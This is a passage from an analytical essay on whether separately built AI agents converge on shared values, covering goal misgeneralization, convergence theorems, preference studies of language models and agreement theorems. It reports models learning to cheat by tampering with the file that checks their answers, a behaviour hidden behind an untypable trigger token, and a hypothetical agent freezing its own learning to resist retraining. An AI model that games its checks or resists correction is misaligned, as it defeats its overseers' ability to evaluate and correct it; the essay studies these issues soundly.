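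Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without further reward data. They used a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, to compare images from the new levels with images from training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person chose between them. The agent trained on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice. The test covers only one game, but there the original rewards were consistent with both goals, and a single choice by a person was enough to identify the right one.

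Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the problem a mathematical form. A *proxy* is a goal that leads to the same best behaviour as the true goal in most training levels. A *distinguishing* level is one in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent more than a set amount of true reward. Suppose that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy within ε of the best possible average. Their first theorem concerns the case

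$$\alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

Some policy within the margin ε then pursues the proxy perfectly after training and scores badly on the true goal wherever distinguishing levels are common. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the true goal in all of them loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may never correct it.

The condition also holds when α and ε are both zero. Even perfect optimisation therefore does not prevent a policy from pursuing the wrong goal if no training level distinguishes the two goals, as in the rewired rooms. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not how likely training is to find it, which depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or offers more frequent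 signs of progress.

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is more encouraging. It concerns training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, instead of maximising average reward over a fixed set of levels. A policy's **regret** in a level is the gap between what it earns there and what the best policy would earn. Any policy that comes within ε of the best possible result against this adversary also comes within ε of the best average reward on every mixture of the available levels. In the two rooms, if a policy pressed the button, the adversary would choose the new wiring, where that policy earns 0 out of a possible 10. To do well against the adversary, a policy has to reach R on both wirings.

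In experiments with small grid mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on a fixed range of levels produced goal misgeneralization. Current regret-based methods resisted it better, though not always. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes developers can train in situations where the goals lead to different behavior, and that the reward is correct in those situations.

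This result is the most favourable to the inference in this section. If the training levels are varied enough, one reward can lead different learners to behave the same way across the range of situations those levels cover. But someone has to choose the levels deliberately and must already have settled on the reward.

### The same answers under different instructions

A similar ambiguity arises in large language models from the wording of prompts. Developers train them on tasks that a program can check, and a model sometimes learns to cheat the check instead of doing the task, which researchers call **reward hacking**. If every training prompt includes an invitation to cheat, the rules "cheat" and "cheat when invited" fit the model's rewards equally well. Only prompts without the invitation can distinguish these rules.

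*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The model has to write an arithmetic expression, but it can also tamper with the file that checks the answer. During training only, the researchers added a sentence hinting at this loophole to the prompt. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared, so neither model had learned to cheat in general, even though both had been rewarded for cheating.

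This technique, known as inoculation prompting, also works when a model learns by imitating examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on programming answers that passed the one test shown in the prompt and failed the others. When the training prompts asked for this behaviour, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the request. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The experiment has no reward function, so it parallels the rewired rooms only loosely, but the models did generalise differently from the same training answers.

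In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training. The study used reinforcement learning, so it is a closer parallel to the rooms. Changing how the prompt described the task changed how the same rewarded behaviour generalised. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has since used this technique on its models, in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study that found it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

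In their own experiments, Africa and Holmes trained models on a mix of sound and reckless advice about extreme sports. In one version, an English sentence labelled the reckless examples. In the other, the label was an invented token that no user can type. Without a label, the two versions gave dangerous advice about equally rarely. But when a user typed the English sentence to Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models, 32% of the first version's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.1% of the second's. According to Africa and Holmes, the second version still had the behaviour, but only an input that users could not type would trigger it. Comparing the two versions only on ordinary prompts would therefore have wrongly suggested that training had given them the same dispositions.

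### Do the theorems describe trained systems at all?

All the agents in these experiments are neural networks, while the strongest convergence theorems are about tabular algorithms. Some researchers think the theorems still roughly describe what happens when a network trains, while others think they are irrelevant. This disagreement arose in an online exchange between Campolo, who works on AI that can reflect on its values, and Alex Turner, whose essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* had started a long debate.

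Turner argues that trained agents do not generally aim at reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, making them more likely to occur again in similar situations. A system trained this way need not represent reward or care about it. The CoinRun agents fit this account well, since each coin strengthened their habit of running right, and they kept running right when doing so no longer brought reward.

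Campolo accepted that human beings are not simple reward maximisers, but maintained that the convergence theorems are valid for reinforcement-learning algorithms and that the usual description of these algorithms as maximising reward isn't particularly misleading. Turner asked for a concrete case in which the theorems apply to an interesting task with an algorithm such as PPO, which was used to train the CoinRun agents. Campolo said that he was not familiar with PPO, but argued from practice that nobody would use these methods if the theorems did not hold to a reasonable degree. He said that a developer who puts reward in place A wants an agent that goes towards A, and usually gets one.

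Turner accepted the observation, agreeing that one can say "the network implements a policy which reliably reaches A". But he rejected the inference that the agent therefore cares about reward, or will try to get it in new circumstances. CoinRun supports his objection. Its agents reliably reached the coin while it stood at the right-hand end, which is enough for Campolo's remark to be true, but their success did not indicate what they would do when the coin was moved.

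Turner also gave reasons why the theorems fail to apply. They require the agent to try everything infinitely often, and a robot that attempted this would soon destroy itself. A language model in training will never try every possible sequence of words even once, so guarantees for a finite number of steps would also take effect too late to matter. Finally, a capable agent might set its own learning rate to zero. In Q-learning, its step sizes would then have a finite sum, and its estimates would stop changing. If A had done this before the rewiring, no amount of reward for reaching R would have moved it out of L.

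The point about learning rates applies only to an agent with access to its own training, which neither A nor the CoinRun agents had. Turner said that he would doubt the theorems' relevance even without these obstacles. Another participant took a middle position, saying that the basic algorithms have guarantees in the limit but lose them once developers add function approximation and the adjustments that PPO makes.

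Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal policies, arguing that developers often use algorithms that provably converge to them. He conceded in a footnote that the proofs were for tabular methods, which nobody uses for serious work. His critic replied that almost none of the interesting theorems survive function approximation. That is a little too strong, since Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem covers linear features, but a network that plays CoinRun from raw images is very different from that case. The critic added that the set of goals agents might learn is very different from the set of reward functions that might train them. Turner later wrote that his disagreement about optimal policies had been a serious error.

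Campolo was defending a way of describing reinforcement learning. He drew no conclusion about whether different agents would want the same things, so he was not inferring shared values from convergence theorems. He separately hopes that an AI could reach sound moral conclusions through reflection, and he expects those conclusions to depend on its algorithm, training environment and initial biases.

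### Networks that learn to seek reward

One commenter on Turner's essay argues that a network may learn to seek reward even if the algorithm that trains it does not. The commenter imagines two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network with no memory and no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone then swaps the levers and stops the training, the network keeps pulling the one on the left forever, like A after the rewiring.

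If the network has a memory and a record of its past rewards, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time during training, it learns to adapt even after its weights are fixed. When the rewarded lever changes, the network pulls the wrong one a few times, gets nothing, and switches. Training has produced a second learning process inside the network, and this inner process does respond to reward. On this view, whether a trained system seeks reward depends on its memory, the variety of its training, its size and the amount of computation, and depends very little on which algorithm trained it.

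The argument is sound but limited, and it explains the CoinRun result. Langosco and colleagues' network had no memory of earlier moments, and it never needed to check where the reward was during training. A network with a memory, trained on both wirings of the two rooms and able to see its rewards, could learn to try a button, notice the result and adjust.

Another commenter goes further and expects any sufficiently intelligent system to aim at reward, because a good planner will predict which actions yield the most reward and choose those. People are a difficult case for this claim, since many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect experiences, and some give up their lives for others. The commenter replies that people do pursue reward but estimate it badly, and that more capable people come closer to maximising it. A third participant objects that many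 highly capable people choose against their own pleasure when it conflicts with what they care about most, so intelligence alone does not determine whether an agent pursues reward.

Even if all advanced systems came to seek reward, they would not necessarily share a terminal value. The goal "my reward is high" is indexical, like "I drink the coffee", so each system would want something different.

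## Language models whose measured preferences grow alike

Researchers had to infer the CoinRun agents' goals from where they ran, but they can ask a language model which of two described outcomes it prefers, repeat this thousands of times, and compare the answers of different models. One large study found that more capable models have more similar preferences. This is probably the strongest evidence that separately built AI systems are developing similar values, and a defender of the inference could cite it without mentioning a theorem.

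### From forced choices to a utility function

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. A model with no preference may always answer "A", so they also swapped the order of the outcomes and averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split.

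The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, mainly those whose ranking was still unclear. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. If the mean for x is higher than the mean for y by m, and the two variances add up to s², the chance that the language model chooses x is

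$$\Phi(m/s).$$

Here Φ stands for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. When m and s are both 1, the chance is 84%.

A utility function fits well only if the choices are consistent. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no ranking of the three. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

The main text of *Utility Engineering* describes 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, and an appendix lists 33 that most of the experiments used. They range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. The newest came out in December 2024, so the comparison does not cover the much more capable models released since.

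### How similarity rises with scale

Each model now has a list of 500 utilities, one per outcome. To compare two lists, u and v, Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple. The choices reveal only differences in utility, so the zero point is a convention. If we shift each list so that it averages zero, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. In the two-room world, A's utilities for ending in R and L would then be ½ and −½, B's would be −½ and ½, and their similarity would be −1.

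The researchers sorted the models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that similarity rose substantially with accuracy, across different model families. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in accuracy and found that utilities for each outcome varied less within the more accurate groups.

Both results appear as charts, and the text gives no average similarity. For a sense of scale, in another experiment in the paper, a language model answered as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. In a related test with 150 proposals for US policy, most of the language models clustered closely together.

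Some of the rise in similarity could come from better measurement. Random error lowers the correlation between two models' measured utilities. Suppose the true correlation between their preferences is 0.8. If preferences account for only 40% of the variance in each model's measured utilities and noise accounts for the rest, the expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If preferences account for 95%, it is 0.76. Smaller models answer less consistently, so their measured preferences would look less alike even if scale had no effect on what they prefer.

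The models are also not independent of each other. Of the 33 on the list, 23 belong to the Llama or Qwen families, and models from one developer probably share much of their training.

Many of the outcomes are also indexical, meaning that they refer to whichever model is being asked. Of the 20 examples in the appendix, 12 address the model as "you", including "You receive $500,000" and "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google." Two models that both give the Google job a high utility match on that outcome, but only one of them can have the job. High similarity on these outcomes would show that the models rank prospects for themselves in the same way, while agreement about global poverty is closer to a shared aim.

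### Why shared data could be enough

Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that the models' preferences grow alike because developers train them on overlapping text. They draw an analogy with earlier findings that large models come to represent facts about the world in similar ways.

If they are right, no convergence theorem for reinforcement learning is needed. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, and this stage has no reward function of the kind the theorems require. Suppose that in a large body of text, a share p of the people who choose between the two rooms choose R. A model that gives R a probability of q has an average prediction error of

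$$-\,p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.9, two networks with different designs and training algorithms will both learn to predict R about 90% of the time, provided that each learns this text well. If the writers had mostly chosen L, both networks would have learned that instead. The networks have a common limit because they have common data, and the limit is a forecast of what people write.

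The result does not confirm a theorem either. Mazeika and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, whereas value convergence across agents requires agents that start out wanting different things and come to agree. A network's weights are random when training begins, so it has no terminal values to give up. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so any method of training on the text could have produced the same pattern.

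Later stages of training may also make models more alike. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), citing other research, attributes the growing similarity of models' outputs to overlapping data, shared alignment methods and the repeated use of model-generated text. Reusing such text could pass habits from one developer's model to another's.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also argues that language models absorb human values from human text, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. But he says that they have no goals of their own, only those that come from users' prompts, and that they lack the kind of drive evolution gave living things. If he is right, two models could apply the same human values in their answers without sharing a terminal value, because neither would have one.

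The shared-data explanation still gives the inference some support. Developers train on much of the same text, and if they continue to do so, their models may stay similar in practice. But that similarity would depend on the developers' choices and would not be a general feature of capable agents.

### Where developers' models disagree

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for disagreement instead. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in conversations with Claude, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. The model has to choose between following the instruction and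 giving good business advice.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, which the researchers used to score the replies. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement. Of about 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. The first count is high partly because twelve models form 66 pairs, and disagreement in any one pair is enough for a scenario to be included.

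In the scenarios with high disagreement, the models' priorities often differed by developer:

| Developer | Values its models expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | Efficiency and resource optimization, professional and technical excellence |
| Google and xAI | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

Some other values, such as business effectiveness, did not divide clearly by developer, although some models expressed them 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues say the consistent differences could come from pre-training data, alignment training data or the developers' written specifications for model behavior.

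We can't tell from this study how much the models agree overall. The researchers chose scenarios for the conflict they contain, then examined priorities only where the models disagreed most. They also asked Claude 4 Opus which expressed values distinguished each model from the others.

The two studies are compatible, because models can have highly correlated preferences and still disagree about a large number of cases. If two models' utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs of outcomes that they rank in opposite orders is

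$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}.$$

Two models whose preferences correlate at 0.9 would disagree on about 14% of pairs, or some 18,000 of the 124,750 pairs in *Utility Engineering*. Most of these disagreements would be about outcomes that both models rate nearly equally. Any two models may agree on easy comparisons, such as preferring a kayak to an asteroid strike, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for hard choices.

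Models from one developer can also differ considerably. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) presented 32 moral dilemmas ten times each and measured how readily models endorsed harming someone for a greater overall benefit. On its statistical scale, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 were about 1.7 points apart, while Google's Gemma 3 was 1.03 points above OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Whether the preferences survive rewording

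If small changes in wording alter a model's preferences, a similarity between two models could also depend on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for this sensitivity. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. They report high correlations between the utilities from the different versions. These results are reassuring about the two models, but both come from one developer.

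Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability in five models from five developers. They asked 180 survey questions about social and political opinions, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. In another test, models compared versions of job application letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

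Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. They asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option.

Mazeika and colleagues could reply that their method already allows for indifference, because averaging over both orders records it as an even split. The two teams also calculated preferences differently. The new test covers only one model and one kind of outcome, so it does not refute the convergence result. If other models also chose the neutral answer, they would agree with GPT-4o completely. The question format can therefore make models seem more or less alike than they are.

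Studies of narrower preferences give mixed results:

- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Describing the situation differently moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.
- *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated from models' choices how much they would pay for features such as a view or a higher floor. Under paraphrasing, Llama's estimates were generally the least stable. One of GPT-4o's runs gave a value close to zero for the floor.

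Stable choices might still not be goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. This confirms that each model's choices fit a single ranking, but the rankings can still differ between models.

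The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. This outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other language models then judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

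| Comparison | How often the entry written under the first condition won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore produce better or worse work, and the judges could tell the difference, but a preferred outcome did not reliably affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences influence behaviour elsewhere. Earlier evidence gives some support for such influence. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a favourite is close to the original forced choice, whereas an agent with a terminal value would be expected to put some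 effort into achieving it.

### Different data and opposed rewards

If shared training data explains why models' preferences grow alike, models trained on different text should have different preferences. A direct test would be to train two large models from scratch on collections of text whose writers express different values. Using collections with no documents in common would not be enough, because two random halves of the web would express nearly the same mix of opinions. If the models' preferences still grew alike with scale, shared data could not be the whole explanation.

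In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment of this kind on the later stages of training. They started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on large amounts of text. They trained copies of each to imitate answers from either WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

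Of the dataset examples related to these topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Training shifted the models in the same directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. Qwen models, which come from a different developer, showed the same general pattern when trained on the same answers, whereas copies of a single model grew apart when trained on different ones. The models learned by imitation, without a reward function.

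Bhatia and colleagues also trained the same models towards opposite preferences. They had another model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting replies as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing replies in the other. They applied three algorithms to a Llama model already trained to imitate one of the earlier datasets.

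The labels hardly mattered with PPO, which learns a reward from the marked pairs and then trains the model to maximise it. On immigration, the probability of a supportive reply changed by 0.00 with supportive labels and by −0.02 with opposing ones. DPO, which adjusts the model directly from the pairs, strongly reinforced support when the labels favoured it, with a drift of 0.53, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the labels were reversed. SimPO, a simpler variant, produced a drift of 0.15 towards support.

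Bhatia and colleagues think that PPO had so little effect because it penalises the model for departing from its starting point. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the policy that best balances reward r against the penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose A and B start as copies of a model that chooses room R 80% of the time and then receive their usual opposite rewards of 1 and 0. With β at 10, A then chooses R about 82% of the time and B about 78%. With β at 0.2, A chooses R 99.8% of the time and B only 2.6%. In the experiments, too, a smaller β allowed larger changes.

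Under a strong penalty, two systems with opposed rewards can thus give nearly the same answers, even after training has converged. In tabular Q-learning, the reward still matters after the effect of the starting estimates has faded. Here the penalty preserves the starting model's preferences and the reward has little influence, so similarities between the trained systems may only reflect what they had in common before reinforcement learning.

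## What a theorem about shared values would have to prove

A common reward, overlapping data or a strong penalty for departing from the starting model can make agents alike, but the likeness then comes from something the developers gave all of them. A theorem about value convergence across agents would have to start from agents with different goals and describe how those goals change.

### Goals as the moving quantity

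In the convergence proof for Q-learning, a table of estimates moves, and the update takes each table to the next. A theorem about shared values would need goals in place of tables. Let g stand for an agent's goal and F for the rule by which that goal changes from one stage to the next. The theorem would have to show that

$$\exists g^{*}\; \forall g_0:\quad F^{n}(g_0) \to g^{*} \;\text{ as } n \to \infty.$$

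In words, there is a single goal g* that the agent approaches from every starting goal.

The two-room world can illustrate what such a rule would do. Suppose one number, w, describes an agent's goal. The agent gets w for each step that ends in R and 1 − w for each step that ends in L. A has a w of 1, B has a w of 0, and any agent with w above ½ heads for R. Suppose also that the rule moves w halfway to 0.7 at each stage.

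| Stage | A's w | B's w | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.709 | 0.678 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.7003 | 0.6993 | 0.001 |

B starts to prefer R at the second stage. After ten stages, the distance between the two goals is 1/1024 of its original size, and the agents' starting goals matter as little as starting Q-tables do after long Q-learning. The figure of 0.7 is arbitrary. A rule that halved each goal's distance from 0.1 at every stage would bring the agents together in room L just as quickly, so a theorem of this form would not show that the shared goal was good.

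Q-learning with exact updates also fits this form if we treat the reward function R and the table Q as a pair:

$$(R,\, Q) \;\mapsto\; (R,\; T_R\,Q).$$

Here T_R is the Bellman optimality update for that reward function. It contracts the distance between tables but leaves the rewards unchanged, so the rewards of A and B, which differ by 1 before learning, still differ by 1 after a million sweeps. The proof also doesn't cover a learner whose reward function changes over time.

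If each agent had its own contraction rule, their goals could converge to different points. For example, if A moved halfway to 0.7 at each stage and B moved halfway to 0.2, both goals would converge, but A would end up in R and B in L. The shared end point also could not be an indexical goal such as "I get the coffee". The measure of distance should treat two reward functions as the same goal if they differ only by potential-based shaping or a positive multiple.

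### One end point, several or very many

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pictures the final goal of a self-revising AI as a path through the space of possible goals. He asks how many points in that space such paths can converge to. If there is only one, every AI ends with the same goal. If most points are possible end points, the goal an AI ends with depends on where it started. The number could also be somewhere in between, or zero if the paths never settle.

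Each of these possibilities has a simple counterpart in the two rooms.

| Rule for changing w | End points | A and B after ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| Move halfway to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7003 and 0.6993 |
| Replace w with w²/(w² + (1 − w)²) | 0 and 1, or ½ for an agent that starts there | 1 and 0 |
| Leave w as it is | Every w | 1 and 0 |
| Replace w with 1 − w | None, except for an agent that starts at ½ | 1 and 0, after changing places ten times |

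The second rule strengthens whichever preference an agent already has. Two agents that start at 0.4 and 0.6 reach 0.0015 and 0.9985 after four stages. Each agent's goal converges, but the distance between the two goals grows from 0.2 to almost 1. So even a proof that every agent's goal converges would not show that the agents come to agree.

Häggström suggests that if there are several end points, AI developers should work out which are most desirable and start each system in the right **basin of attraction**, the set of starting goals that lead to a given end point. Under the second rule, the basin of 1 consists of every w above ½. Developers would still have a choice, though a narrower one than if any goal could last.

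### Learners that average their estimates

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proves that learners with different rewards can converge to the same limit. The agents act in one environment and communicate over a network. Each agent observes the state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. Together they try to maximise the long-run average of all their rewards, without a central controller to collect the rewards.

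In one of their two algorithms, each agent has a critic and an actor, like the CoinRun network. At every step, each agent does three things:

1. It adjusts its critic by a temporal-difference update that uses its own reward.
2. It adjusts its policy towards actions that its critic rates highly.
3. It exchanges critic parameters with its neighbours and replaces its own with a weighted average.

Agents never send each other their rewards, but information about those rewards spreads through the averaged parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge when the critics are linear.

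Suppose that A and B share a cart, keep their usual rewards of 1 and 0, and average their tables after every sweep. The calculation below tracks the entry for a step that ends in R, and it keeps the discount of 0.9 instead of the long-run average that Zhang and colleagues use.

| Sweeps | A before averaging | B before averaging | Both after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
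| 3 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 3.76 | 2.76 | 3.26 |
| Limit | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

For a step that ends in L, A and B swap places in the second and third columns, and the average is the same. At each step, one agent gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so the average reward is always ½ and every action has a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The two agents reach identical tables, but the tables don't favor either room.

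The agents' own rewards have not changed. In every sweep, these rewards make the two estimates differ by 1, and averaging removes the gap. If the agents stopped exchanging estimates, their tables would differ again after one more sweep.

The agreement also depends on which team objective the designer chooses. If A's reward had twice the weight of B's, a step that ends in R would be worth about 6.67 and a step that ends in L about 6.33, so both agents would take the cart to R. In the theorem, agents with different rewards reach one limit, as the inference requires, but they agree because the designer chose the team objective and built in the averaging step. Developers of rival systems might not do either of these things.

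Agents could also average their goals directly. If A and B each replaced w with the mean of their two values, both would have w = ½ after one stage. Two A-agents and one B-agent would reach ⅔. Each group would agree on a goal, but that goal would depend on who was in the group, so different starting goals would still not all lead to the same end point.

### Theorems about agreement in belief

Other theorems show that agents can reach agreement without a designer imposing it, but they agree about matters of fact. The best known is Aumann's 1976 theorem, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) presents with a short proof. Two agents start with the same prior probabilities and then receive different private information. If their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Probabilities are common knowledge when both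 agents know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between the agents. This set divides into the cases that the first agent can tell apart using its information. In each case the first agent gives the event the same probability, q₁, so the event's probability across the whole set is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second agent gives q₂. Since q₁ and q₂ are both the probability of the same event within the same set, under the shared prior, they must be equal.

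Agents can also reach agreement by talking. In an example from Liang, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the true state is 1. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Carly knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. They repeatedly announce how likely they think it is that the state is 3 or 4. Bob says ⅓ and Carly says ½, and in the second round both repeat their figures. Carly can now rule out state 4. If the state were 4, Bob would have started out knowing only that it was 4, 5 or 6, and after her first announcement he would have worked out that it was 4 and changed his figure. She changes her own figure to ⅓, and they agree from then on.

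Bob's and Carly's wishes play no part in this. They might have a bet that Bob wins and Carly loses if the state is 3 or 4. As long as both report honestly, they would still announce the same numbers, and at the end Bob would hope that the state was 3 or 4 while Carly would fear that it was.

In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved a result that does not require a shared prior. On one interpretation, described in *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), agents who start with compatible opinions and keep applying Bayes' rule come to agree. Opinions are compatible, roughly, if neither agent gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible. This condition is essentially necessary, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

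Suppose the "switch" button in the two rooms becomes unreliable and works with a fixed but unknown probability. A initially expects it to work 90% of the time and B expects 10%, and each gives its initial estimate as much weight as ten trials. After both watch 1,000 trials with 600 successes, A's estimate is 609/1,010, or 60.3%, and B's is 601/1,010, or 59.5%. The gap has shrunk from 80 percentage points to less than 1. A uses its estimate to predict how soon it can leave L, and B uses its estimate to predict how soon it can leave R.

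A theorem about beliefs could have implications for what agents pursue if their goals depended on a belief. For example, someone might want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. *Convergence and Compromise* describes this as a motive to promote the good *de dicto*, and contrasts it with wanting a particular thing that one happens to think is good. A person with only the second motive might help the poor, but would not change course on learning that something else was better.

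If there were evidence about what is good, agents with the first motive and compatible opinions might come to pursue the same things. But they would have shared a terminal value from the start, and only their opinions about how to satisfy it would have converged. Evidence about the good would not change the goal of an agent like A, which only wants its steps to end in R.

### Agreement through reflection

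Campolo, who defended the convergence theorems in the exchange with Turner, argued in 2025 and 2026 that reflection can change what motivates an agent. He claims that, for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would lead it to act morally, though he calls the argument speculative.

Campolo's argument starts from an agent that has good and bad experiences, which reinforce some of its behaviour and discourage the rest. True beliefs usually help such an agent get what it seeks, so it learns to reason reliably. In time it reasons about itself and notices that intense suffering seems to matter more than other things. The argument's main premise is that suffering seems to matter in this way to any rational conscious agent, regardless of who suffers.

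Campolo supports the premise with a thought experiment. In the first case, you learn that you will soon suffer greatly unless you push a button. In the second, a stranger will suffer unless you push it, and you will feel no guilt, pity or satisfaction whatever you choose. He expects many readers to push the button both times, and thinks the same kind of reasoning leads them to do so.

A critic can accept that result but argue that readers may already care about strangers before they start to reason. A learner rewarded only for its own experiences would push the button in the first case, but in the second its table would give pushing and not pushing the same value. The dispute is about whether reasoning alone could give such an agent a reason to push in the second case.

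In his later version, Campolo describes an agent moved by several forces, such as reflexes, habits, emotions and a sense of what is worth doing. Each force pushes more or less strongly for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the strongest total push. Reasoning changes the agent's sense of what is worth doing. Once the agent reflects on its own motives, it comes to prefer acting on that sense over acting on the other forces.

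Reasoning would therefore be the rule F that changes the agent's goal. But Campolo assumes here that agents of this kind, after enough learning and reasoning, come to agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. He says he has argued for this elsewhere and does not yet have a formal account of the reasoning involved. Reinforcement learning helps explain how his agent learns to reason, but no convergence theorem for it shows that reasoners end up with the same goal.

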